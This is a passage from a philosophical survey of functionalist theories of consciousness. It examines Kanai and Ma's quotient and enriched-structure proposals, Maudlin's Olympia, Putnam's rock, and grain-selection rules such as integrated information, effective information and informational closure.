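C(S, x) = C(T, y).

Kanai and Ma claim that if functionalism is true, experience depends only on a state's place in the quotient, the machine that results from merging all states with the same future behaviour. They do not say which quotients are accompanied by experience.

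They also offer the quotient as a precise version of what Chalmers meant by "organization". But an organization in his sense has components, and the quotient has none. The two-register machine, its one-way redesign and the wheel with four stops share a quotient, but by his definition they have three different organizations. The proposal is closer to the behavioural reading of his grain condition, and his own remarks count against that reading.

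Kanai and Ma deny that their view is behaviourism, because the quotient covers everything a system would do in any situation, not just what it actually does. This distinguishes it from a crude behaviourism about actual responses. But behaviourists also appealed to dispositions. According to Kanai and Ma's own theorem, a system's complete input-output behaviour determines its whole quotient, so the states and transitions add nothing to a full list of the system's dispositions. In their June paper, they compare the construction to a behavioural criterion.

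### Complete tables and unfolded networks

A table that pairs each current input with an output usually has a different quotient from a brain, because its outputs don't depend on earlier inputs. A complete table has an entry for every possible input history, and each entry leads to the correct next entry for each possible input. This table has the same quotient as the system it copies. According to canonical functionalism, its states therefore share every property of experience with the corresponding states of that system.

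The same is true of an unfolded network if its complete behaviour matches that of a network with feedback. It is also true of Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, provided the whole room would respond as a Chinese speaker would in every circumstance.

Kanai and Ma present these results as conditional and say they do not endorse the view that lookup tables are conscious. If the quotient fixes experience, a complete copy of a conscious person in table form would be conscious. Anyone who denies that such a copy would be conscious must say what else the table lacks.

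The challenge is fair, but many functionalists can answer it easily. Chandaria and colleagues distinguish at least five varieties of functionalism, each of which treats a different level of organization as critical for consciousness. A functionalist who follows Chalmers can reply that the table has no parts that interact as neurons do. Only functionalists who have already accepted the quotient have the awkward commitment.

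The theorem is also stricter than these examples suggest, because it requires the same outputs after every finite input history, however long. In the two-register machine, the first input affects the output forever, so no finite table or one-way network has exactly the same quotient. This would be a poor reason for a canonical functionalist to deny that any finite table shares a person's experience, because a person's life is finite, and what someone feels today should not depend on whether a table copying him would still work in a million years. If the comparison covers only a human lifetime, a large enough table or unfolded network meets the requirement.

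### Adding interventions and internal readouts

In June, Kanai and Ma called this construction incomplete. They still accept the theorem, but they now think the quotient describes a system only at its outer boundary. It leaves out the internal features that theories of consciousness often refer to, such as feedback, self-monitoring, or a "global workspace" that makes information available throughout the brain.

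In a companion paper, *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026), Ma and Kanai similarly argue that early machine-table functionalism neglects internal mechanisms, timing, and the way a system's ongoing activity affects what it does next. A lookup table and a network with feedback, for example, can give the same outputs through radically different mechanisms.

The new construction still merges states that respond alike, but it tests them more thoroughly. An experimenter can supply inputs, intervene inside the system by setting, holding or damaging something there, and record several variables together, including internal ones. Two states x and x′ merge only if

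recording of J from x, given a and w = recording of J from x′, given a and w

for every admissible intervention a, every input sequence w and every admissible set of readouts J. The recordings must agree at every later time. The resulting *enriched structure* consists of the merged states, how each input and intervention moves the system between them, and what each set of readouts would show. If the only readout is the system's output and the experimenter can do nothing but supply inputs, the enriched structure is the original quotient.

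In the two-register machine, the extra tests do not separate any more states, because the outputs already distinguish all four. The original quotient has only labels, outputs and responses to ordinary inputs. The enriched structure adds the effects of interventions. Setting *x* to 1 moves the machine from A to C and from B to D, and setting *y* to 1 moves it from A to B and from C to D.

### Three ways to build the two-register machine

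Kanai and Ma compare three devices with the same outputs. The first has two physical registers, which it overwrites at every step. The second is an unfolded circuit that has separate nodes *x*₀, *y*₀, *x*₁, *y*₁ and so on, up to a final step T, and sets each node only once. The third is a table that stores the right output for every input history.

Holding *y* at 0 distinguishes the registers from the unfolded circuit. Suppose both devices start at 00 and every input is 1. The output is normally 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and so on. If an experimenter clamps the *y* register at 0 from step 1 onwards, *x* keeps copying that 0 and the output stays at 0. In the unfolded circuit, setting *y*₁ to 0 changes only one copy of *y*. The next copy, *y*₂, is still 1, so the output becomes 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. No intervention on one node corresponds to the clamp, because the experimenter would also have to set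 *y*₂, *y*₃ and every later copy to keep the output at 0.

The table fails an even simpler test, setting *x* to 1 when it would have been 0. In the register device, this changes every second output from then on. In the table, which doesn't store *y*, the experimenter could change the stored output for the current history, but the later outputs would stay the same because they have their own entries.

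| Device | Reading the current *y* | Holding *y* at 0 | Setting *x* to 1 once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two registers | One register | One clamp | Affects later outputs |
| Unfolded circuit | A different node at each step | A new setting at each step | Affects later outputs |
| Output table | No part stores it | No counterpart | No counterpart |

Kanai and Ma allow that a table could pass if it had physical parts that changed and affected one another as *x* and *y* do. But it would then be a working copy of the mechanism rather than just a table of outputs.

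The unfolded circuit nearly passes. Briefly changing the *y* register at one step affects later outputs in the same way as setting that step's node. The row of six cells does not behave this way, because it stores past inputs rather than copies of *x* and *y*. Kanai and Ma's circuit differs from the registers only because no single part of it plays the role of *y* throughout the run.

A machine can have feedback even if no single cell holds *y* throughout. Suppose an engineer gives the machine two cells for *y* and uses one at odd steps and the other at even steps. Signals still travel round a loop, but holding *y* at 0 means clamping both cells. If the two cells count as one component, Kanai and Ma need a reason for not treating all the circuit's nodes *y*₀ to *y*ₜ as one component too. They could point out that the machine reuses its two cells, whereas the circuit uses each node once, but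 they leave open whether this physical difference matters to experience.

### The parity machine and the one-way redesign

The parity machine's second bit, *q*, never affects the output, so the original quotient merges states *a* and *b*, which differ only in *q*. Interventions alone do not separate them, because the output is the same whatever value an experimenter gives *q*. Reading *q* does, so the enriched structure has four states if *q* is an admissible readout and two if the output is the only one.

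Kanai and Ma do not discuss this case in their June paper. They require admissible readouts to belong to the system's own physical organization. If *q* has its own register, *q* seems to qualify because it changes in a regular way and responds to interventions. Yet in May they called the difference between *a* and *b* an implementation detail.

The dancing qualia argument gives a reason to leave *q* out. Before the surgeons flip the switch, the backup circuit mirrors the neural circuit's activity but, like *q*, affects nothing else. Chalmers says that such a circuit is irrelevant to functional organization. If it counted, installing it would already change the person's organization, and Chalmers could not appeal to unchanged organization to support his assumption that the person still sees red.

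The one-way redesign of the two-register machine replaces *y* with *z*, which equals *x* XOR *y*. Suppose both machines are in state A, and an experimenter sets *x* to 1 without changing the other register. The original moves to C and next outputs 0, while the redesign moves to D and next outputs 1. Pairing the registers differently does not remove the difference between the machines, because only the original's registers influence each other. The enriched structure therefore distinguishes two wirings that are identical in the quotient.

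The enriched structure can reveal a difference in wiring only after someone has decided what the components are. It distinguishes the redesign from the original only if the registers are the variables that the experimenter may set and read. In the redesign, the experimenter can work out *y* by reading *x* and *z* together, and can change *y* without changing *x* by setting *z* to the right value. If this counts as a single admissible intervention on *y*, the redesign responds exactly as the original does. The wheel with four stops also responds exactly as the original does if turning it from A to C counts as setting *x*.

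### What "admissible" leaves open

Kanai and Ma try to prevent an observer from making this decision arbitrarily. They call a way of grouping physical states *intrinsic* if it meets five conditions:

- physical processes inside the system produce the transitions between groups;
- admissible interventions change these transitions and the readouts in a regular way;
- renaming the variables makes no difference;
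- each group has its own causal role;
- the present group, the input and any intervention together determine the next group.

These conditions exclude fanciful codes that map a rock's states onto a mind's, but they allow more than one description of an ordinary machine. In the parity machine, both *p* alone and the pair of *p* and *q* appear to satisfy them. The conditions are also partly circular, because an intervention is admissible if it belongs to the system's own organization, and one test for that organization is how it responds to admissible interventions.

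This choice can put the view close to behaviourism or close to biology. If the only inputs are sensory and the only outputs are muscle movements, the result is the original quotient. If an experimenter may also block a single ion channel and measure the chemistry inside a cell, a chip shares a neuron's structure only if it copies that chemistry. Kanai and Ma acknowledge that they have not shown how to choose the right scale.

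The mathematics is also less complete than it was for the quotient. Kanai and Ma say it is an open question whether similar uniqueness and minimality results hold for the enriched structure. For a simple deterministic machine, one could treat each momentary intervention as an extra input and each readout as an extra output, and then apply the old theorem. But the result would be unique only for that list of interventions and readouts, and the theorem gives no way to choose the list. The definitions have also been worked out only for deterministic systems with finitely many states that change in discrete steps, whereas brains are continuous and noisy.

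### The preservation theorem

Kanai and Ma use the enriched structure to define when an artificial system has the same organization as a brain. Their states, inputs, interventions and readouts must match up so that corresponding interventions always have corresponding effects. A film of a brain does not meet this condition, because nothing in the film would respond to a change as the brain would.

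Kanai and Ma then prove a *preservation theorem*: if some property of experience depends only on this organization, then two systems with the same organization share that property. They point out that this follows almost immediately from their definitions, and that the substance is in the assumption that the property depends only on the organization, and in what counts as the same organization.

The theorem therefore gives no new reason to think that a silicon brain would be conscious, because it rests on the assumption that experience depends only on organization, which someone who thinks that living tissue matters will reject. Chalmers at least argues for a similar assumption, by describing what would follow if it were false. Kanai and Ma's more modest aim is to answer people who say that a simulated brain cannot be conscious because simulated water is not wet. They show that the comparison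 with water is not enough, since a computer might have the relevant organization as well as simulating it, so a critic has to say what the computer would lack.

Real devices never match a brain exactly, so Kanai and Ma add an approximate version. They assume that differences in organization and in experience can be measured, and that the difference in experience is never more than L times the difference in organization. If two systems' organizations differ by less than ε, their experiences then differ by less than Lε. This conclusion again depends on the assumption, which simply rules out the possibility that a tiny change in organization could end all experience.

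This guarantee also weakens over a long series of replacements. If each of 1,000 imperfect chips changes the organization by up to 0.001, the total change could reach 1. The theorem then allows experience to differ by as much as L, which might be the difference between vivid experience and none.

### Maudlin's Olympia

The enriched structure depends on what a system would do in other circumstances, so Maudlin's objection about idle machinery applies to it. Maudlin (1989) developed the objection in *Computation and Consciousness* by describing an imaginary computer called Olympia. He begins with a more ordinary machine, Klara, whose memory is a series of water troughs, each storing one bit by being full or empty. Suppose that computation can produce experience and a particular run of Klara's program produces a toothache.

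Maudlin rearranges the troughs from left to right in the order Klara would visit them during this run. He then replaces her with an arm that moves along the row, filling and emptying the troughs as she would have. The arm does the same thing whether the troughs were full or empty to begin with, so it is not running Klara's program and, according to the computational theory, does not have a toothache.

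Next, Maudlin adds a copy of Klara for each step of the run. A block of wood jams each copy's gears in the state that Klara would have reached by that step, and a chain connects the block to a float in the trough. If the water level ever differs from what it should be on this run, the float moves, the block comes out, and that copy takes over from the arm. The whole device, called Olympia, responds correctly whatever the troughs contain at the start, so it runs Klara's program. But on the run that was supposed to produce a toothache, the floats stay still and none of the copies moves.

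The computational theory therefore implies that Olympia has a toothache with the copies connected and none without them, although the physical activity is exactly the same. Maudlin thinks this cannot be right, because what someone feels at a given time should depend on the physical activity at that time. In another version, the chains slowly rust. The theory implies that the toothache stops once the chains are too weak to pull out the blocks, although nothing else about the run has changed.

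Eric Barnes replied in *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991) that Olympia does not compute, because computation requires the input to be an active cause of what the machine does. Kanai and Ma give a related answer. They count a response that a system would have given as part of its organization only if the part responsible for that response is active in producing the system's present state. Both registers in the two-register device meet this condition, since the device reads and rewrites them at every step. The jammed copies of Klara do not, so connecting them does not give Olympia the organization of a conscious system. (Kanai and Ma call Olympia's arm the idle part, but the arm does all the work and the copies are idle.)

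This is close to what Maudlin wanted. He allowed that running a certain kind of program might be necessary for experience, provided that the system's physical activity directly supported the program's conditionals. But the rule about active parts does not remove every case of the problem. Both registers in the two-register device are active, and a wedge that would jam the device only in the unused state 11 still changes how *x* and *y* would respond to an intervention. The wedge thus changes the device's enriched structure without changing anything that happens on the run.

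The rule can also conflict with the requirement that the present state determine the next one. For example, the two-register device could have a third register, *w*, which starts at 0 and changes to 1 if *x* and *y* are ever both 1. From then on, the device reverses every new value of *y*. On a run where *x* and *y* are never both 1, *w* is idle. But without *w* in the description, *x*, *y* and the input don't determine the next value of *y* in every case. Including *w* solves this but makes an idle part belong to the organization, which the rule excludes.

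It is also unclear what "active" means in a brain. Maudlin imagines two identical recordings of a person's brain activity. Between the recordings, someone cuts a connection joining neurons that are silent in both. He thinks it would be absurd if this changed the person's experience. The rule gives the same answer if silent neurons are not active. But a neuron that fires for red and stays silent for green may contribute to an experience of green by staying silent. Such neurons count as active if a part is active whenever a change in its state would have changed what happened. But then the jammed copies of Klara are active too, because a copy that came free would have stopped the arm.

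### Metabolism

Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, argue that Kanai's approach leaves out what makes a system matter to itself. Hunger matters to an animal because the animal has to keep itself alive. A machine that people build and maintain has nothing at stake, even if the causes and effects inside it follow the same pattern as those in a brain. They conclude that this pattern is not enough for experience.

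Bishop and Nasuto base this on the work of the biologist Robert Rosen, who held that living things have *closure*, meaning roughly that the whole organism's activity produces and maintains each of its parts. They also cite a proof by Rosen's student Aloisius Louie that closure is all or nothing, so nobody can reach it by gradually adding parts to a machine. They do not restrict experience to biology, since an artificial system might maintain itself in the right way.

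Bishop and Nasuto also object that "the right organization" is an abstract type, and that someone has to decide which systems belong to it. But they rely on closure to say which physical processes are conscious, and closure is also a type that many different organisms share, so if being abstract is a problem for organization, it is a problem for closure too.

Kanai and Ma answer biological objections in general by saying that if metabolism matters, metabolic variables belong in the enriched structure, and that critics must explain what role metabolism plays. Bishop and Nasuto do propose a role, so this answer does not refute them. The answer also shows that almost any objection can be accommodated by adding variables to the enriched structure.

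Gradual replacement is a harder problem for them. A chip does not grow or repair itself the way a neuron does. If a single chip destroys closure, the first replacement ends all of the person's experience, and a hearing implant presumably would too. If closure survives because the rest of the body still maintains itself, it might also survive replacement of the whole brain, since the heart, liver and skin would still be alive.

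Bishop and Nasuto could say that experience depends on closure within the brain, and that closure ends somewhere in the middle of the series. But if closure has no degrees, experience disappears when surgeons replace one particular neuron. Mogensen's appeal to vague boundaries does not help here, because this boundary is sharp. If Bishop and Nasuto say instead that experience fades gradually, they need something other than closure to explain the fading, and they have to accept that Joe is mistaken about his experience. Someone who shares Schwitzgebel's doubts about Joe may be willing to accept that.

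Nasuto also helped build a robot controlled by a culture of living rat neurons. Bishop and Nasuto say the robot showed no evidence of agency or understanding, and conclude that living tissue is not enough without the metabolic organization of a whole organism. But the culture also lacked the organization of a rat's brain, so a functionalist would have expected the same result.

### What gradual replacement preserves

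In Chalmers's series, each chip corresponds to one neuron. Silencing a neuron in the original person has the same effects on all the other cells as silencing the matching chip in Robot. The person and Robot therefore share an enriched structure, as long as the admissible interventions and readouts concern only the activity of whole cells. They also share a quotient, because systems that agree on all these interventions and readouts agree in their outputs.

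Kanai and Ma cite the fading and dancing arguments as favouring their own view. The arguments do support the claim that the enriched structure is enough to fix experience, but not the claim that the quotient is. Every system in the series has the brain's enriched structure at the level of cells, so if experience stays the same throughout, that is evidence that this structure is enough. To show that the quotient is enough, Chalmers would need a series leading to systems that share only their behaviour with the brain, such as a complete table. But, as with the growing device, the person's beliefs might disappear along with the brain's parts, and switching between the whole brain and a table might create a new person.

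None of this shows that a complete table has no experience. The fading argument might even extend to the quotient on Pelczar's undemanding view of belief, but without a view like that, the argument does not support the quotient by itself.

The replacement arguments also help settle which interventions should be admissible. Blocking an ion channel inside a neuron has no counterpart in a chip, so if such interventions counted, the person and Robot would have different enriched structures. But replacing a neuron's insides leaves the person's beliefs as they were, so anyone who finds Joe's mistake incredible has a reason to leave out interventions inside cells. The same reasoning may also allow a description that leaves out individual cells in the visual areas, but not in the parts of the brain that form beliefs.

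## Choosing a grain from the system's own dynamics

The replacement arguments offer some guidance about grain, but only through judgments about what a person would believe or notice. Some researchers have instead looked for a rule for determining the right grain from the system's own behaviour. They don't want to leave the choice to an observer, because what a system feels should not depend on how someone describes it.

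### Putnam's rock

In 1988 Putnam showed that an observer who is free to group a rock's states can match the rock to any sequence of states. He considered a rock between 12:00 and 12:07, and an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. Radiation from the surroundings keeps changing the rock slightly, so it is never in the same total state twice. Putnam grouped the states the rock passes through in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes and called the group A. He called the remaining states B. Under this description, the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the automaton does. If going through the right sequence were enough for a mind, the rock would have every kind of mind.

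Chalmers objected that the match holds only for that particular run. If the weather had been slightly different, the rock might have left group A for a state that belonged to neither group. But he then showed that a small addition repairs Putnam's argument. The system needs a *clock*, which reliably goes through a series of different states, and a *dial*, which stays wherever someone sets it.

Suppose an automaton without inputs has four states, and its rules lead from A to B, B to A, C to D and D to C. The observer counts the clock's successive states as A, B, A, B while the dial is at 1, and as C, D, C, D while it is at 2. If someone had set the dial to 2, the system would have gone from C to D, as the rules require. Every conditional in the rules therefore holds, even for states that never occur, although the clock only ticks and the dial does nothing. Most physical systems contain something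 that could serve as a dial, such as a mark on a rock.

Chalmers concluded that automata without inputs have too little structure to describe a mind. Combinatorial automata are much harder to fake. A fake of one with three components would have to store the whole previous state in each component, so it would triple in size at every step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large after 100 steps.

This answers Putnam but does not choose a grain, because a brain implements many automata at once. Chalmers accepts that an observer may pick whichever description suits their purpose, and that each is objectively true of the brain. He also suggests that a mind belongs to a system together with one of its automata, so one piece of matter could support several minds. This leaves open which of the true descriptions fix experience.

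### Lerchner's mapmaker

Lerchner's *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) argues that even the states of a real computer depend on an observer. In Lerchner's view, physics contains only continuous processes, and computational symbols exist because a conscious "mapmaker" sorts them into a finite alphabet. The same changing voltage could stand for Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, the symphony backwards and upside down, or a series of share prices. Lerchner concludes that computation presupposes consciousness and so cannot produce it.

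In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai reply that the argument runs together three tiers of choice:

- *Labels* say what a state stands for, such as a musical note or a price. Any label is as good as any other, and changing it changes nothing in the system.
- A *partition* says where the system ends, which variables it has and which interventions count. Scientists choose it with the help of a theory, and experiments can show that they chose badly.
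- A *grain* is the level of detail at which to analyse the system once the partition is settled. A mathematical rule can select it from the system's own transitions.

Ma and Kanai agree with Lerchner about labels, but reply that partitions and grains can be wrong in a way that labels cannot. An engineer can rename the values of *y* in the two-register machine "red" and "blue" without changing any prediction. But if he claims that *y* has no effect on *x*, he can set *y* and see that he was wrong when *x* changes.

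Lerchner would say that a list of permitted interventions is just another alphabet. A good reply to the charge that every such list is arbitrary is that a list can be mistaken, but more than one list can be free of mistakes. For example, the two-register machine can be described correctly by *x* and *y* or by *x* and *x* XOR *y*. Ma and Kanai accept that theory must guide the choice of partition. They claim only that everyone who uses the same partition and rule should arrive at the same grain. Researchers have proposed several such rules.

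### Integrated information and effective information

Under integrated information theory's *exclusion* rule, as Kanai and Ma explain, a system can have experience only at the scale of space and time where its integrated information is greatest. This scale can be coarser than that of the system's smallest parts.

Suppose a machine has four switches in two pairs, A and B. At each step, both switches in A turn on if both switches in B were on. If not, A's switches swap values if exactly one of A's was on, and otherwise both turn off. B follows the same rule, with A and B reversed. The theory's full calculation is long, but a simplified score shows how the pairs, treated as units, could score higher than the individual switches. This score is the number of bits of information about the next state that the least damaging cut destroys.

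B affects A only through whether both of B's switches are on. If every setting of the four switches is equally likely, both are on a quarter of the time, and cutting the influence destroys 0.81 bits. The switches therefore score at most 0.81. Each pair can also be treated as one unit, which is on only when both its switches are on. Each unit then takes the other's previous value. If each unit is equally likely to be on or off, cutting the influence in either direction destroys 1 bit. By this simplified score, exclusion would assign any experience to the level of pairs and none to that of switches.

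To measure Erik Hoel's *effective information*, an experimenter sets the system to each of its states equally often and calculates how many bits the chosen state gives about the next one. This involves no cuts. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey, illustrates the measure with a four-state machine. States 1, 2 and 3 each lead to one of those three at random, and state 4 always leads back to itself.

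If the experimenter starts the machine in each state equally often, all four next states are equally likely, so there are 2 bits of uncertainty about the next state. Knowing the starting state leaves log₂3 ≈ 1.58 bits in three cases out of four and none in the other, or 1.19 bits on average. The effective information is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits. If the experimenter groups states 1 to 3 into a single state, the machine has two states that each always lead to themselves, and the effective information rises to 1 bit. Hoel calls this kind of increase *causal emergence*. *When the map is better than the territory* (2016) gives an eight-state example with a gain of 0.45 bits.

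The coarse description scores higher in both cases partly because the experimenter changes the mixture of starting states. State 4 is the starting point in a quarter of the trials when the four states are treated separately, but in half of them when the states are put into two groups. The gain is real under those interventions, but it is not obvious why a person's experience should depend on how evenly someone would spread the interventions.

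### Levels that predict themselves

Another approach looks for coarse levels that need no help from the details they leave out. A coarse level is *informationally closed* if its own past predicts its future as well as the full system's past would. For a level Y of a system X in which only the present matters, the condition is

I(next Y; present X | present Y) = 0.

The left-hand side is the number of bits of information that the full present state adds about the level's next state once we know the level's present state.

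*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) illustrates closure with gas molecules in two connected chambers. Suppose there are four molecules, and at each step one chosen at random moves to the other chamber. If three are on the left, their number will fall to two with probability 3/4 and rise to four with probability 1/4, whichever three they are. The number on the left is therefore closed, although it has only five possible values and the molecules have sixteen arrangements. Choosing which molecules are on the left, as well as how many, also gives no extra control over the later numbers.

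In the two-register machine, the level that keeps only *x* is not closed. Suppose the inputs are fair coin flips that the observer does not see. Each new value of *y* is then as random as a coin flip, and *x* takes that value one step later. The past values of *x* give no information about the next one, but the present *y* determines it. A description that keeps only *x* therefore lacks 1 bit of information about the next *x* at every step.

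Rosas and colleagues connect closure with causal states, the classes of pasts that give the same predictions. A level is *computationally closed* if its causal states are groups of the full system's causal states. In the gas, each arrangement of the molecules is a causal state, and grouping the arrangements by the number on the left gives the causal states of the coarser level. Rosas and colleagues prove that every informationally closed level is also computationally closed, as long as the level groups the system's momentary states. The converse is false. The values of the register *x* look like coin flips given only its own past, so it has a single causal state, which groups together all of the full machine's causal states. The level is therefore computationally closed, even though the past of *x* predicts its future less well than the full machine's past does.

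Causal states are still useful for sorting the closed levels. A part of the system that produces pure noise is informationally closed, because nothing else helps predict it, but it has only one causal state. Rosas and colleagues therefore treat it as equivalent to a level that never changes. They also treat two exact copies of a process as one computation. The remaining levels form a nested hierarchy, from the full system to a single state. For example, a random walk through clusters of nodes has closed levels for the node, the cluster and the cluster's size.

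### Whether experience belongs to a closed level

Chang, Biehl and colleagues (2020), in *Information Closure Theory of Consciousness*, propose that a process is conscious if and only if it is informationally closed in a non-trivial way. They point out that single neurons are noisy, while experience seems stable. Averages over time and patterns across many neurons are steadier, so processes at that level may be informationally closed. But the level cannot be too coarse, because a variable with two values could not carry the detail of a visual scene.

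These observations fit the proposal but are weak evidence for it, because people's experience might depend on what each of their neurons does even though they are not aware of their neurons as neurons. Chalmers's premise about mistaken subjects gives a better reason to accept the proposal. Suppose a closed level of someone's brain includes everything his judgments depend on. Changing details below that level would then not affect his later judgments or, if the brain is random, their probabilities. If such changes greatly altered his experience, he would not notice, however carefully he attended. Anyone who finds dancing qualia absurd therefore has a reason to think that experience depends on nothing below that level.

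A Hopfield network, a simple model of memory, shows what such a level could be like. The network stores patterns of active and silent neurons and tends to settle into the pattern most like its present state. Rosas and colleagues show that the degrees of match between the present state and each stored pattern form a closed level. If a network of 100 neurons agrees with its only stored pattern in 75 places, its chance of retrieving that pattern is the same whichever 25 neurons disagree.

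But the case of the person depends mainly on supposing that the level includes everything his judgments depend on, and closure does not guarantee this. In the two-register machine, *z* = *x* XOR *y* forms a closed level if the observer sees the inputs, because the next *z* depends only on the present *z* and the input. Yet this level leaves out the output and the loop between *x* and *y*. A level can also be closed because it discards all information about the system's state, since a description that puts all states into one group predicts its own future perfectly.

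A closed level also does not have to keep the system's division into parts. When the Hopfield network stores several patterns, its closed level has several variables, each of which depends on all the neurons. These variables don't meet Chalmers's requirement that every component have its own physical region. A philosopher who thinks that experience needs interacting parts could accept all the results about prediction and still deny that such a level is enough for experience.

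Chang and colleagues exclude the emptiest levels by requiring a conscious process to carry information about its environment. They measure its degree of consciousness by

I(next Y; present E) − I(next Y; present E | present Y),

where E is the environment. This does not exclude much. Suppose a lamp copies a signal that alternates perfectly between on and off. The present signal gives 1 bit about the lamp's next state. But the lamp's present state already determines its next one, so the signal adds nothing to it. The lamp scores 1 − 0 = 1 bit, and the theory implies that it is slightly conscious. Chang and colleagues accept that some passive systems could be conscious if their inputs were reliable enough.

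They also allow several conscious levels in one system, which exclusion rules out. They acknowledge that this creates a problem. If two independent processes both meet the condition, so does the pair, and the theory does not determine whether there are two subjects, one larger subject or all three.

### Two rules that disagree

A small change to the survey's four-state machine makes closure and effective information select different grains. States 1 and 2 still lead to one of the first three states at random, and state 4 still leads to itself. State 3 now leads to any of the four states with equal probability.

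| Grouping of states | Effective information | Informationally closed |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 separate | 0.69 bits | Yes |
| 1 and 2 together, 3 and 4 separate | 0.71 bits | Yes |
| 1, 2 and 3 together, 4 separate | 0.79 bits | No |
| All together | 0 bits | Yes |

The two-state grouping, which merges states 1, 2 and 3, has the highest effective information of all fifteen groupings. It is not closed, because the machine can go directly to state 4 from state 3 but not from state 1 or 2. The coarse description replaces these chances with their average, 1/12. Only one closed grouping lies between the full description and the empty one, and it keeps state 3 separate.

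Being in state 3 could feel different from being in state 1 if experience depended on the closed level with three states, but not if it depended on the grain with the most effective information. The conflict arises because Hoel's rule does not require the states in a group to behave alike. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) makes the same point in general terms, noting that the rule maximizes effective information without penalizing groupings that fail closure. Closure rules out some groupings but does not choose among those that pass, so a theory that requires a single grain must add another rule.

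### What the 2026 proposals leave open

Closure is one of Kanai and Ma's five conditions for an intrinsic grouping of states. In their June paper on simulated consciousness, they say that a system can have several intrinsic groupings at different grains and that they have no principle for choosing one, though they mention integrated information and effective information as candidates. They also allow that one system might have experiences at several grains at once, in which case a simulated brain could be conscious at its own coarse level whatever happened in the hardware.

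The preservation theorem compares two systems at a grain that someone has already fixed, so it holds without a method for choosing the grain. But anyone who wants to know what a particular system experiences needs such a method.

Kanai and Ma also question integrated information theory's choice of units. Its supporters take the hardware elements as given when they analyse a computer, but Kanai and Ma suggest that a true unit might be a mixture of several elements. This could help a simulated brain qualify as conscious, but it makes the choice of grain harder. If mixtures count as units, *z* = *x* XOR *y* could be a unit of the original two-register machine. That machine has feedback when described by *x* and *y* but not when described by *x* and *z*, so whether it passes a test for feedback could depend on which units the theory allows.

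In *Symmetry as a common origin of hierarchical emergence and abstraction*, Rosas (2026) adds a stricter test for coarse levels that covers their past as well as their future. The details below a closed level don't improve predictions of its future, but they may hold extra information about its past. The register *y* is an example when the inputs are unseen coin flips. Nothing in the machine helps to predict the next *y*, so *y* is closed, but *x* stores the previous value of *y*, which *y* itself does not reveal. Rosas shows that certain symmetries in a system's transitions guarantee levels that are self-contained in both directions, provided the probabilities of the system's states do not change over time.

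This test would exclude *y*, and it might matter if experience depends on traces of the past. But it does not select a single grain either. A system with many symmetries has a hierarchy of levels that pass, and the full description always passes.
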